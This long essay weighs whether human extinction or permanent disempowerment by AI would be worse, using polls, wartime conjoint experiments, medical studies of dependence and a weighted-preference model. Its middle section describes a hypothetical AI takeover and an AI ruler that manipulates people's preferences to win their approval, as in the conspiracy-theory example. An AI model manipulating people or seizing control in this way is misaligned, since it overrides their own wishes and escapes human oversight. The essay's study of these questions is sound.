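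Few people expected to survive a nuclear war. Only 3% of Britons thought they had a good chance of living through one, and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Gallup found that just 5% of Americans rated their chances "very good". So the Britons who chose war probably expected to die in it, but they may not have expected everyone to die. *The Shadow Of Death*, a chapter on American fears at the time of the missile crisis, describes many Americans as seeing nuclear war as a possible tragic end to a noble cause. They may have assumed that some people would survive, since a cause usually needs somebody left to benefit from it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan later asked whether "better dead than red" makes sense if "dead" means all of humanity.

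### Ukrainian choices in wartime

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the conflict between survival and self-rule much less hypothetical. *At any cost* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2024) describes a conjoint experiment with 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022. *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) reports a repeat with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025. Half of them got the original version, and the rest got one with higher costs.

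Respondents imagined that President Zelensky and his team were considering different strategies for the war. They chose one strategy from each of four pairs. The features of each strategy varied randomly and independently, as the table shows. The original version covered the next three months, and the higher-cost version covered the next year.

| Feature | Best level | Middle level | Worst level |
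|---|---|---|---|
| Political outcome | Full autonomy, with the possibility of joining the EU or NATO | Neutrality, without that possibility | A ceasefire and a Russian-controlled government |
| Territory conceded | None | Crimea | Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk |
| Civilians killed | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Soldiers killed (original) | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Soldiers killed (higher-cost) | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
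| Risk of a nuclear strike (original) | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Risk of a nuclear strike (higher-cost) | 5% | 10% | 45% |

Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate each one's average effect. In 2022, people were 36 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy that led to a Russian-controlled government than one that led to full autonomy. In the repeat, the gap was about 31 points. Conceding all three territories made people 20 points less likely to choose a strategy in 2022 and about 12 points less likely in the repeat, which was still a larger effect than that of the highest death tolls or nuclear risk.

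A large average effect could mean either that people weigh autonomy against lives or that they refuse to weigh them. Dill and colleagues used two tests to find out which. If people weigh the two, a high death toll should put them off less when the war ends in full autonomy than when it ends in Russian control. The death toll made about the same difference in both cases, so there was no sign of this kind of weighing.

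If people rule out certain outcomes, deaths should matter mostly when both strategies end in the same way. Suppose a woman in Kyiv must choose between full autonomy with 24,000 civilians killed and a Russian-controlled government with 6,000 killed. If she rules out Russian control, she picks autonomy despite the deaths. But if both strategies lead to autonomy, she can pick the one that kills fewer people. The answers fitted this pattern. Costs mattered more when the strategies had the same outcome. When the political or territorial outcomes differed, each cost changed the probability of choosing a strategy by less than 6 points.

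But someone who puts a very high but limited value on autonomy would make the same choices, as long as the harms on offer didn't outweigh it. The version with greater harms partly answers this objection. Raising the worst military death toll from 24,000 to 160,000 didn't detectably change how much it affected people's choices, and raising the highest nuclear risk from 15% to 45% put people off only about 4 points more.

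### What the 79% means

In 2022, 79% of people opposed every option that would lead to a Russian-controlled government, according to the Blavatnik School of Government, where Dill works. The later paper describes this figure more narrowly, as the share who rejected such a government when the pair of strategies allowed them to. In the repeat, the figure was 76% for the original version and 77% for the higher-cost one.

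These percentages are averages over choices, and someone who picks at random rejects Russian control half the time. Suppose a share *x* of people always reject it and everyone else picks at random. Then *x* + (1 − *x*)/2 = 0.77, so *x* is 0.54. The same average could also come from 77% who always reject Russian control and 23% who always accept it, or from nearly everyone rejecting it most of the time. The result seems to show that most Ukrainians strongly opposed Russian control, but it is weaker evidence that nearly four in five would refuse it whatever the alternative.

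Opposition to lesser concessions weakened. When neither strategy involved a Russian-controlled government, the share choosing full territorial integrity fell from 72% in 2022 to 65% when the study was repeated. People also became more willing to accept neutrality. The wish for self-rule therefore seems to have been harder to shift than the wish for particular land or alliances, even after almost three years of war.

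People more affected by the war were readier to make concessions, although they were no more sensitive to future deaths. Ethnic Russians in the sample rejected a Russian-controlled government much less strongly than ethnic Ukrainians did, even when they lived in the same place. The interviews took place only in unoccupied Ukraine, so they missed the millions who had left the country, some of whom had presumably put their safety first.

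None of the strategies offered peace in exchange for surrender. Even the least deadly strategy with a Russian-controlled government involved about 6,000 civilian deaths. Respondents also had good reason to think that Russian rule would be brutal, whatever the stated outcomes. So those who rejected Russian rule may have been trying to protect their families as well as their country's freedom.

### People who would not live with the result

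People outside Ukraine weigh its self-rule against lives. In *Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression*, Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner ran a similar experiment with 10,011 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy. Respondents chose between strategies for supporting Ukraine that varied in nine ways, including the cost of aid and the damage to Ukrainian infrastructure.

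On average, people were 11 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy that left Russia with influence over Ukraine's government than one that gave Ukraine full self-determination. Raising Ukrainian civilian deaths from 4,000 to 16,000 made them 10 points less likely to choose a strategy, and raising the risk of a nuclear strike from zero to 10% made them 9 points less likely. The 12,000 additional deaths therefore mattered nearly as much as Ukraine's political independence, whereas in the Ukrainian experiments the political outcome mattered several times as much as any of the harms. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since "influence" over a government is milder than control of it.

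People also disagreed more than the averages suggest. Rudolph and colleagues divided people into quarters by their attitudes to NATO, the United States and Russia. The most pro-Western quarter were 20 percentage points more likely to choose full self-determination than Russian influence. The most anti-Western quarter hardly cared how much territory Ukraine lost, and slightly preferred a neutral Ukraine to a fully independent one. But the two groups reacted similarly to Ukrainian civilian deaths and nuclear risk.

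People seem to care much more about self-rule when it is their own. The Ukrainian answers are probably the better guide to the AI case, because everyone who survived an AI takeover would lose their own self-rule. The Western answers better indicate how much people would mind the disempowerment of others, including future generations.

The financial cost of aid had surprisingly little effect on people's choices. The highest levels of military and economic aid on offer, together worth 0.6% of a country's annual output, reduced the probability of choosing a strategy by about 5 percentage points, compared with 22 for the worst combination of lost territory and Russian influence. So many people who would pay to prevent foreign rule would be reluctant to see others die to prevent it. This is one reason not to estimate how much people want self-government from what they would spend on it.

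### Freedom, safety and prosperity

Ukrainians give more mixed answers when polls ask about freedom and safety without mentioning the hated enemy. An opinion article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes surveys by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology in which the share of Ukrainians who put freedom before personal safety rose from 35% in August 2022 to 46%. Freedom came first for 52% of men and 41% of women. In the east, near the front, 38% put safety first and 34% put freedom first. Nationwide, 34% would give up some rights and liberties to the state in return for more security.

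The share who put freedom before their own safety is well below the 76% or 77% in the conjoint experiment. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that much of the resistance to Russian control comes from something other than a general preference for freedom. Freedom in these polls mostly means freedom from one's own state. A Ukrainian could accept a curfew or censorship from Kyiv to keep her children safe and still refuse any orders from Moscow.

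One of the questions comes closer to comfortable disempowerment. In 2017, 30% of Ukrainians preferred a country with limited freedom and high prosperity to one with guaranteed freedoms and perhaps less prosperity. By 2023, the share had fallen to 24%. But the question didn't require a choice between freedom and survival. People with limited freedom under their own government also still have some say in public life, and a future government might restore the rest.

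### Refusing to trade

If a woman says she would never accept foreign rule, self-government may be a protected value for her. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used this term in 1997 for values that people refuse to trade against others. They found that people with such values tend to be insensitive to quantity, so destroying one ancient forest may seem as wrong to them as destroying ten. These people also tend to get angry when someone suggests a trade, and to deny that a trade is necessary. Some of the Britons who wouldn't choose between red and dead may have been reacting this way.

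Refusals make it hard to measure how strongly someone wants something. We would usually measure this by increasing the incentive to give it up until the person gives in. If she never does, we learn only that her wish is stronger than the largest incentive offered.

In the Ukrainian experiment, the death toll people could accept to avoid Russian control was small compared with extinction. Suppose a man always rejects Russian control in the version with larger losses, even when accepting it would mean 120,000 fewer soldiers killed, 18,000 fewer civilians killed and a nuclear risk of 5% instead of 45%. If a nuclear strike would kill a million people, the lower risk would save another 400,000 lives on average, for a total of 538,000. That is about 1.8% of a population of 30 million. If he counts every death equally, his choices imply only that he considers Russian control at least 1.8% as bad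 as the death of everyone in Ukraine. He may think it is far worse than that, but his choices don't show it.

One could instead take him at his word and give self-rule infinite weight. But then the slightest reduction in the chance of machine rule would justify any risk of extinction, which hardly anyone would accept. Infinite weights also don't work for someone with two protected values. The mother with the half-written book might say that she would never trade away her children's lives either. If both wishes have infinite weight, she can't work out which outcome is worse by adding them up.

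Many people also give up a protected value when they think about it longer. In experiments in 2000, Baron and a colleague found that people who said they would never make a trade often changed their minds after trying to think of exceptions. They were also more willing to trade when the harm was small and unlikely. A survey about AI could use the same method by asking people who say they would rather die than live under machines whether they would make the same choice for their children.

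Baron and Spranca also thought protected values usually come from rules about what a person must not do. A soldier may refuse to surrender because surrendering is shameful, even if he thinks defeat with few deaths is better than defeat with many. The Ukrainian experiment asked people to choose a strategy for their own side, so some answers may reflect this kind of refusal. A wish not to surrender wouldn't count against disempowerment if machines took over without anyone surrendering to them.

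### From foreign rule to machine rule

The Cold War and Ukrainian choices differ from the comparison between extinction and disempowerment in several ways.

| | Red or dead, 1961 | Ukraine, 2022–25 | Extinction or disempowerment by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would rule | A feared human enemy | An invading human enemy | Machines |
| Life under that rule | Many expected cruelty | Many expected cruelty | Comfortable or harsh |
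| Hope of later liberation | Yes | Yes | No |
| The respondent dies if there is no foreign or machine rule | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Free people survive somewhere | Probably | Yes | No |

Hatred of the enemy probably makes people sound more opposed to losing self-rule than they would be if a courteous machine ruled them. Ethnic Russians' weaker objection to control from Moscow fits this explanation. But it also fits an objection to rule by outsiders, since some ethnic Russians may not see Moscow as an outsider. People who see machines as the ultimate outsiders might object to machine rule as strongly as most Ukrainians object to Russian rule.

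The hope of liberation has the opposite effect, making people's answers understate how much they would object to a permanent loss of self-rule. A Briton who chose to be red in 1961 could hope that communism would one day collapse, as it did in Eastern Europe in 1989. If the pollster had added that communist rule would last for ever, some of the 31% might have changed their minds.

The last row of the table seems the most important. A Ukrainian soldier who dies defending Kyiv may leave behind a free country, with his children in it. His willingness to die is good evidence that he wants self-rule for his people more than he wants to live. But extinction would frustrate that wish too, along with his wishes for his own life and his children's.

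This makes it risky to infer from people's willingness to die for freedom that they would prefer extinction to machine rule. The inference holds only for someone whose wish is an aversion to machines governing people, so strong that they would rather there be no people at all. The 21% of Britons who chose nuclear war come closest to expressing that view, but even they may have been thinking of their own deaths, or of a war that some free countries would survive.

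### Questions about AI

Expert surveys have mentioned both extinction and disempowerment, but usually to ask how likely they are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) quotes a question from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

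The question's writers chose the word "similarly", and respondents only had to give a probability, so the answers don't show whether researchers consider the two outcomes about equally bad. A researcher who thinks comfortable machine rule would be much better than extinction could reasonably leave it out of the estimate, because it isn't similarly severe. Another might include any permanent loss of control. Two researchers could therefore both answer 5% while expecting quite different futures.

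The answers also seem fairly rough. In an earlier survey, one group of researchers gave a median of 5% for AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment. A different group gave 10% for the same outcomes resulting from people's inability to control AI, even though that is only one of the ways AI could cause them.

Kestin and Soares asked nearly the same question at a public event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares argued that advanced AI was likely to kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate rose from around 50% to around 70%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so its views are a poor guide to other people's. Because the question combined the two risks, the rise also doesn't show whether people became more worried about extinction, disempowerment or both.

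An informal poll on an internet forum did distinguish disempowerment from extinction. The organiser listed outcomes ranging from a catastrophe of suffering, through human extinction, to a peaceful AI takeover after which human welfare rises rapidly, and asked people for the mildest one they would still call "doom". About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. That suggests they thought it less bad than extinction, but 21 people with a keen interest in AI risk are not a representative sample of the world's population.

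The participants may also not have been judging the outcomes by their own wishes. One counted even a gentle takeover as doom because it would greatly reduce the value of the long-term future. Another rejected the milder scenarios entirely because powerless people who were in the machines' way would, in this participant's view, soon be dead. To learn how someone like the second participant ranks comfortable disempowerment, researchers would first have to get them to imagine that the machines would keep looking after people.

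## Would people come to accept disempowerment, and would that make it less bad?

A woman who says she could never be content under machine rule is expressing a wish, but she is also predicting how she would feel, and she may be wrong. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but many people have lost control over their bodies and daily routines, and doctors have asked them how living that way compares with death. Being unable to get out of bed is very different from having no say in humanity's future. Still, medicine is where researchers have best studied how people trade independence for life and how they see the trade afterwards.

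### Conditions that patients rate as worse than death

Between July 2015 and March 2016, Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern questioned 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. All were at least 60 and had a serious illness such as advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease. The patients rated a series of conditions on a five-point scale from worse than death to much better than death, according to *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, the researchers' post on the website of CHIBE, a centre at the university. The table combines rounded figures from Daily Briefing's *What's worse than death?* (2016) with figures for the milder conditions from *Worse than death?* by the palliative care doctor Ross Albert (2016).

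| Condition | Patients who rated it as bad as death or worse |
|---|---|
| Bowel and bladder incontinence | About 70% |
| Relying on a breathing machine | About 70% |
| Being unable to get out of bed | About 70% |
| Being confused all the time | About 60% |
| Relying on a feeding tube | About 55% |
| Needing care around the clock | More than 50% |
| Using a wheelchair, being in constant moderate pain, or staying at home all day | Less than 15% for each |

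These patients minded dependence far more than moderate pain, which is hard to explain if all they wanted was to feel well. But the conditions they dreaded most resemble harsh disempowerment. Someone living comfortably under AI rule could still walk, wash and go out, and would have lost less personal independence than a wheelchair user in a town with no ramps.

The researchers also warn against taking the answers literally. A patient asked only about incontinence may forget the parts of life it would leave untouched. Most of the patients didn't have the conditions they were rating. The Penn Gazette reports that none of the 180 had any limit on life-sustaining treatment in their medical records, although a majority rated life on a breathing machine as worse than death. Some may have expected to recover, and perhaps no doctor had raised the subject.

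Circumstances also affect which lives people consider worse than death. *Does context matter?* describes an experiment in which people in Britain valued 12.2% of possible health states as worse than being dead. When the question added that they had three months to live and limited support, the share rose to 24.6%. In Ireland, the share rose from 5.3% to 14.7%. People's answers about machine rule would presumably also depend on how well they expected the machines to look after them.

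### Assisted death in Oregon

Some patients act on such judgments. Oregon lets adults with less than six months to live obtain a lethal prescription, and Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) counts 400 people who died this way in 2025. Of these, 89% had been concerned about losing autonomy, 89% about being less able to do what made life enjoyable, 65% about losing dignity, and 37% about pain or the prospect of it.

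A few hundred people a year choose an earlier death partly because they want to stay in charge of their own lives. This doesn't show that most people would do the same. These deaths made up about 1.0% of all deaths in Oregon, and the patients were unusually well educated. They could also report several concerns, so the figures don't show which one was decisive.

They were also giving up little time. A 76-year-old with weeks to live may prefer death to dependence, but that doesn't show she would have given up forty healthy years to avoid it. Another 100 of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025 never took the drugs and died of other causes, so they may have wanted the choice more than the death. Extinction by AI would give nobody that choice, so it would be a poor substitute for what Oregon offers people who want to control how their lives end.

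### How people live with the loss

People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but can't speak or move their limbs, usually because of a stroke in the brainstem. In the classic form, they communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) asked members of a French patients' association to rate their lives from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before they fell ill. Of the 65 people in the analysis, 47 (72%) rated their lives at zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 (28%) had a median of −4.

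Only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, but 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships. These figures are mildly encouraging for a mother who fears machines will leave her children with nothing useful to do.

The happy share is uncertain because so many people are missing from the results. The researchers invited 168 people, but only 91 replied, and 26 of those left out too many answers to be included. The share could be anywhere from 28% (47 of 168), if all the missing people were unhappy, to 89%, if all of them were happy. Bruno and colleagues think most of the likely biases made the results too positive. For example, the people who left out the ratings were in more pain, and many respondents needed a carer's help to answer, which can make it awkward to complain.

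Someone can also be happy without wanting to go on living. Among those who answered, 58% didn't want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, including about half of the happy group, though only 7% wanted euthanasia. Refusing resuscitation doesn't necessarily mean wanting to die, since a patient may fear surviving with further damage. But on a preference account, we can't infer from a rating of +3 alone that someone prefers their life to death.

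In a 2007 survey of the same association, by contrast, 67% favoured resuscitation. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues sent that questionnaire to 197 people, got 67 back, and wrote to those 67 again six years later (*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, 2015). Only 30 rated their lives both times, and 21 of them gave the same rating or a better one the second time. Of 23 who had wanted resuscitation in 2007, only 15 still did.

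Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed 13 studies and found that patients mostly reported reasonable well-being, and that carers and health professionals tended to rate patients' lives lower than the patients did. Yet in the studies that asked, between 27% and 68% of patients had thought about suicide or euthanasia. *Quality of life and life satisfaction are severely impaired in patients*, a small study of people on long-term ventilation, reports that a third would have preferred to die. A third is still a lot of people, though well below 70%, and these patients differ too much from those in Philadelphia for a direct comparison.

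Researchers disagree about how much people recover after less extreme disabilities. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) followed people over time and estimated that they regain about 30% to 50% of the well-being they lose. If a disability initially lowers someone's well-being by 10 points, 5 to 7 points of the loss remain. The psychologist Richard Lucas used large surveys in Germany and Britain that measured people's satisfaction before and after major events, and concluded that "adaptation is not inevitable", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*.

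They also disagree about what a patient's good rating means. Rousseau and colleagues mention that illness may change how a patient uses the scale, so that a +3 no longer means what it once did. That would be a measurement error. But illness may also change what matters to the patient. If a former mountaineer now cares mostly about his grandchildren, his rating is accurate even though his wishes have changed.

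Permanence may help people adapt. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) followed people who had just had a colostomy, an operation that redirects waste through an opening in the abdomen. On a scale from 0 to 10, those with a permanent colostomy rated their quality of life at 5.57 after a week and 6.89 after six months, while ratings fell from 5.80 to 5.29 among those who might have a second operation to reverse it. Only 33 people gave usable ratings both at the start and at six months, and patients weren't randomly assigned to the two groups.

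If the same holds for politics, people might get used to AI rule sooner if they were sure it would never end. Failed attempts to restore human government every ten years might keep everyone miserable. But for a person who wants self-government, permanence is what makes disempowerment so bad, so it seems strange to treat permanence as making it less bad because it would also help her stop minding.

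### Which wishes should decide?

How bad people think a condition is can depend on whether they currently have it. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed. They asked how much of their lifespan people would give up to avoid living with a colostomy. Former patients would give up much more than current patients, and about as much as members of the public who had never had a colostomy.

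This may be a reason to trust the people who are living the life being judged. They know what it is like, and the former patients may have been relying on a theory about colostomies instead of their memories. People will also have to live with their later wishes. A rule that always favoured earlier wishes would tie a woman of sixty to whatever she wanted at twenty. People near death often change their minds about what is worth enduring. Daily Briefing describes a 2004 study in which most healthy people said they would refuse treatment that prolonged a life of low quality, while dying people almost unanimously wanted it.

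Such changes aren't universal. In *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021) found that over eight years, 700 of 5,646 older Americans, about 12%, changed whether they asked to limit treatment.

Later wishes are an unreliable guide because they depend on which future comes about. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike it if he became one. Whether or not he becomes a poet, he will wish for something different, so he can't use his later wishes to decide. The choice between freedom and machine rule could have the opposite pattern, with people glad of whichever they had.

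The case for giving weight to present wishes is that many of them don't depend on how the person expects to feel later. Suppose a happily married man learns that if his wife died, he would be content again within three years. He might find this some comfort, but he would still want her to live just as much. Likewise, someone who wants people to govern themselves can accept that she would get used to machine rule and still want to prevent it.

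Other present wishes rest on predictions, some of which are false. A third approach is therefore to ask what a person would want now if she were well informed. Suppose that, of the mother's invented score of 5 for self-government, 3 comes from dread that her family would be miserable under machines and 2 from wanting people to be in charge whatever happens. Good evidence that her family would be happy should remove the 3, but it gives her no reason to drop the 2. Adaptation studies are relevant only to the dread.

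Being well informed is hard to define, however. A vivid enough description of contented life under machines might convert her rather than inform her, as a month in a monastery might. Even people who have lived with a condition can disagree about it, as former and current colostomy patients did. Still, her present wishes, corrected for plain factual mistakes, seem the best standard for judging what living people stand to lose. If we relied on wishes she doesn't yet have, we would be judging how good life would be for the people she and others turned into, which is a different question.

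### When adaptation is a recovery and when it is a symptom

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Wanting what one can't have is unpleasant, and for Elster a preference is adaptive in the bad sense when this discomfort changes it without the person noticing. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, as the Stoics advised. Someone who does this usually comes to value the available options more, while the fox only thinks less of the grapes.

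By this test, many people with severe disabilities have recovered. A locked-in man may come to take great pleasure in dictating letters with his eyelids without persuading himself that walking matters less than he once thought. Some writers whom Bruno and colleagues cite go further and say there is no paradox to explain, because disabled people's reports should be taken at face value.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in India who accepted violence, hunger or lower wages than men because they had never thought they were entitled to anything better. *Livelihoods, well-being, and decision-making among women in the Mid-Himalayan region of Uttarakhand* similarly reports that about 83% of 580 women surveyed recently were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives despite having minimal economic autonomy. Nussbaum judges such contentment against a list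 of things every person should be able to do, including taking an effective part in political choices. Her view implies that people who were content under a machine government would still lack something they were owed.

However, that verdict comes from the list, not from what the women want, so someone who holds a preference account can't use it without giving up part of the account. They could instead say that the women would want more if they knew what was possible, and Nussbaum's examples often support this.

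Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) is more careful about what outsiders can infer. For Khader, a preference is adaptive in the worrying sense if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that didn't support flourishing, and likely to change if conditions improved and the person thought it over. She warns that a woman who seems to accept a bad arrangement may be making a sensible bargain. For example, a wife who eats last may want to eat properly but want even more to keep her home.

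People under machine rule might make bargains of that kind. A man who praises the machines because protest is pointless and the hospitals are excellent may still want human government as much as ever. If so, his wish is frustrated, even though a poll would record him as satisfied. His neighbour may have stopped caring about politics and taken up the violin, which looks more like recovery. Applying Khader's last condition would require offering both of them self-government and seeing whether they took it, which permanent disempowerment rules out.

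### A ruler that can change what people want

A government, unlike a stroke, usually cares whether its victims are content. An AI government might be very good at making people content, by choosing what they read, whom they meet and what schools teach their children.

Carroll and colleagues show how this could happen without malice. In their example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he rates the first one −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. Over *n* rounds, the total is −100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100(*n* − 2). If leaving him alone scores zero, a system that maximises the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever *n* is greater than 2. A machine government that maximised approval would have a similar incentive to accept a few years of anger in return for centuries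 of approval.

A system that followed Bob's original wishes would leave him alone. But if he had started out as a believer, the same system would keep him one for ever. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve, and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI would often do nothing. The danger of freezing people's wishes is a good reason not to govern them permanently by what they wanted in 2026. It is a much weaker reason not to use those wishes to compare two outcomes now, since a comparison doesn't stop anyone from changing their mind.

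There is already some evidence that people approve of AI that weakens their own judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for their potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs or values. Such conversations were relatively rare, but users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe potential. The researchers suggest that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to what people want, or that people may have a robust desire to defer. If people do have that desire, some later approval of machine rule would be sincere and reflect an existing desire.

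*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites evidence that language models already influence how people use language, but says their power to change people's preferences is poorly understood. It also argues that a system that satisfies preferences it has shaped is shaping people rather than serving them.

Suppose that 90% of governments that serve people's real wishes end up with contented citizens, while only 30% of other governments do. Finding contented citizens should triple the odds that their government serves their wishes. But if an AI could produce contentment 90% of the time whether or not it served people's wishes, finding contentment should leave those odds unchanged. These percentages are invented, but only their ratio affects how much the odds change. A 95% approval rating in 2080 under such an AI would therefore be very weak evidence that people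 had got what they wanted.

A desire theorist could object that approval doesn't need to be evidence of anything. On the simplest desire theory, if people in 2080 want machine rule and have it, that is good for them wherever the desire came from. This view is consistent, but it implies that a ruler could make any arrangement good for people by changing their desires enough. Most people would find that hard to accept if the ruler drugged the water supply, and it is no easier to accept if the ruler used a very persuasive school curriculum.

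Every upbringing shapes what children want, so influence alone can't be the problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that public health campaigns deliberately try to change smokers' preferences. Whether influence is objectionable may depend on whether people can see it and later reject it. A smoker who quits after a campaign can still read the case for smoking and start again. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts satisfying an induced preference with the flourishing that comes from a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. Total agreement with machine rule would be a bad sign. Approval would mean more if the machines let their critics speak freely and many people still sided with the critics.

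Manipulation would also frustrate many people's existing wish not to have their values chosen by a machine. The mother may hate the thought of her daughter being cheerfully loyal to the machines more than the thought of her daughter resenting them, in which case later acceptance would make disempowerment worse for the mother.

### Nobody adapts to extinction

Extinction leaves nobody to form new wishes, so nobody can come to terms with it afterward. Later wishes can therefore change only how bad disempowerment is, however much weight they deserve. They will often make it less bad, but they would make it worse if people grew more bitter each year.

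Later acceptance makes little difference for most of the mother's wishes, because comfortable disempowerment was already the less frustrating outcome on most ways of counting. It matters more for someone with a very strong aversion to machine rule. Suppose a man's aversion has a strength of 40, his other wishes add up to 25, and extinction would frustrate only those others. Counting his present wishes, disempowerment is worse, because it frustrates 40 and extinction frustrates 25. If he would come to accept the machines, and only later wishes counted, disempowerment would frustrate nothing. But extinction would then frustrate nothing either, because his present wish to stay alive would not count. Judging disempowerment by his later wishes and extinction by his present ones would be inconsistent.

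Adaptation has a more legitimate role under the concurrence requirement, where a wish stops counting once the person no longer has it. If machine rule frustrates the mother by 5 units a year and she stops minding after six years, her total frustration is 30, instead of the 225 it would reach if she minded for 45 years. On the standard view, her change of heart would usually make no difference.

Young children would have the most adapting to do, and they have the fewest present wishes that disempowerment could frustrate. A four-year-old girl has no opinion about who should run the world, and if AI took over tomorrow, she might grow up never wanting anything different. The wishes that her disempowerment would frustrate today are almost all her parents' wishes for her.

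## Which outcome frustrates more once all the wishes are weighed?

The mother wants some things more than others, and an outcome can frustrate a wish partly. Comfortable machine rule might leave her children healthy and well educated, for example, but with no work that anyone needs them to do. To allow for both facts, we can give each wish a weight *w* for its strength and a fraction *f* for how far an outcome frustrates it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Her loss is the sum, over all her wishes, of weight times fraction:

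*L* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

The scores invented for her earlier add up to 30. The weights below are those scores scaled to total 100 and rounded to the nearest ten. The fractions are also invented.

| Her wish | Weight | Extinction | Comfortable disempowerment | Harsh disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To go on living | 30 | 1 × 30 = 30 | 0 × 30 = 0 | 0.4 × 30 = 12 |
| Her children grow up and thrive | 30 | 1 × 30 = 30 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 0.8 × 30 = 24 |
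| Humanity continues | 10 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| People govern themselves | 20 | 1 × 20 = 20 | 1 × 20 = 20 | 1 × 20 = 20 |
| Her work is finished and read | 10 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Total loss | | 100 | 31 | 70 |

On these numbers, extinction frustrates about three times as much of what she wants as comfortable disempowerment does. Another parent might choose quite different weights, but as long as these are the only wishes, no weights would make disempowerment worse than extinction. Extinction completely frustrates all five, so its total is always 100, the maximum. If she gave self-government a weight of 90, disempowerment's total would be at least 90, and extinction's would still be 100.

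The table assumes that wishes count after death and that she wants there to be self-governing people. Under the concurrence requirement, extinction would frustrate none of her wishes, but it would be bad for her because of the satisfaction she missed. Someone who thinks the wish for humanity to continue doesn't bear on her own good can delete that row, which leaves losses of 90 and 29.

### What extinction spares people

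All five are wishes for something to happen. Extinction frustrates nearly every wish of this kind, because most of what people want to happen requires people, though a wish for the rainforests to grow back does not. For the same reason, extinction fulfils aversions, since once everyone is dead, nobody is in pain, afraid or ruled by machines. The aversion to dying is an exception, but it is the same as her wish to go on living.

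Suppose she also has an aversion, of strength *a*, to human beings living under machine rule. Comfortable disempowerment now frustrates wishes with a total weight of 31 + *a*, while extinction still frustrates wishes with a total weight of 100. Disempowerment is worse for her only if *a* is greater than 69. That would be a very strong aversion, since her own life and her children's lives together have a weight of only 60. A few people may feel this way, but a strong dislike of machine rule falls well short of it.

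For harsh disempowerment, the threshold is only 30, and ordinary aversions could reach it. If she has an aversion of 20 to her children's suffering and one of 15 to living in constant fear, harsh disempowerment frustrates wishes with a total weight of 105, even if she has no aversion to machine rule itself.

A conditional wish for self-government works like an aversion. If someone wants people to govern themselves only as long as there are people, extinction doesn't frustrate that wish.

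It is less clear whether preventing something people are averse to should count in extinction's favor. The answer may depend on which of the two possible bads Heathwood discusses is the real one. If the bad is not getting what one wants, we can treat an aversion to machine rule as a wish for there to be no machine rule, which extinction grants. If the bad is getting what one is averse to, avoiding machine rule by dying may not be a benefit, just as people don't usually count never having had cholera as a benefit.

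This can change the threshold. Suppose satisfying a wish is as good as frustrating it is bad, but escaping something one is averse to adds nothing. Extinction then scores −100. Comfortable disempowerment scores 69 for the wishes it satisfies, minus 31 for those it frustrates, minus *a* for the aversion, which comes to 38 − *a*. Disempowerment is then worse only if the aversion is stronger than 138. If escaping machine rule also counted as a benefit of *a*, extinction would score *a* − 100 and the threshold would be 69 again.

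### Counting self-government once

Counting the same concern more than once can easily make disempowerment look worse. If the mother mainly wants never to see people ruled by machines, all 20 of her points for self-government go to that aversion and none to the wish for self-government. She then loses 80 points under extinction and 31 under comfortable disempowerment. Entering 20 points for the wish and another 20 for the aversion would raise her loss from disempowerment to 51, although she cares no more about self-government than before.

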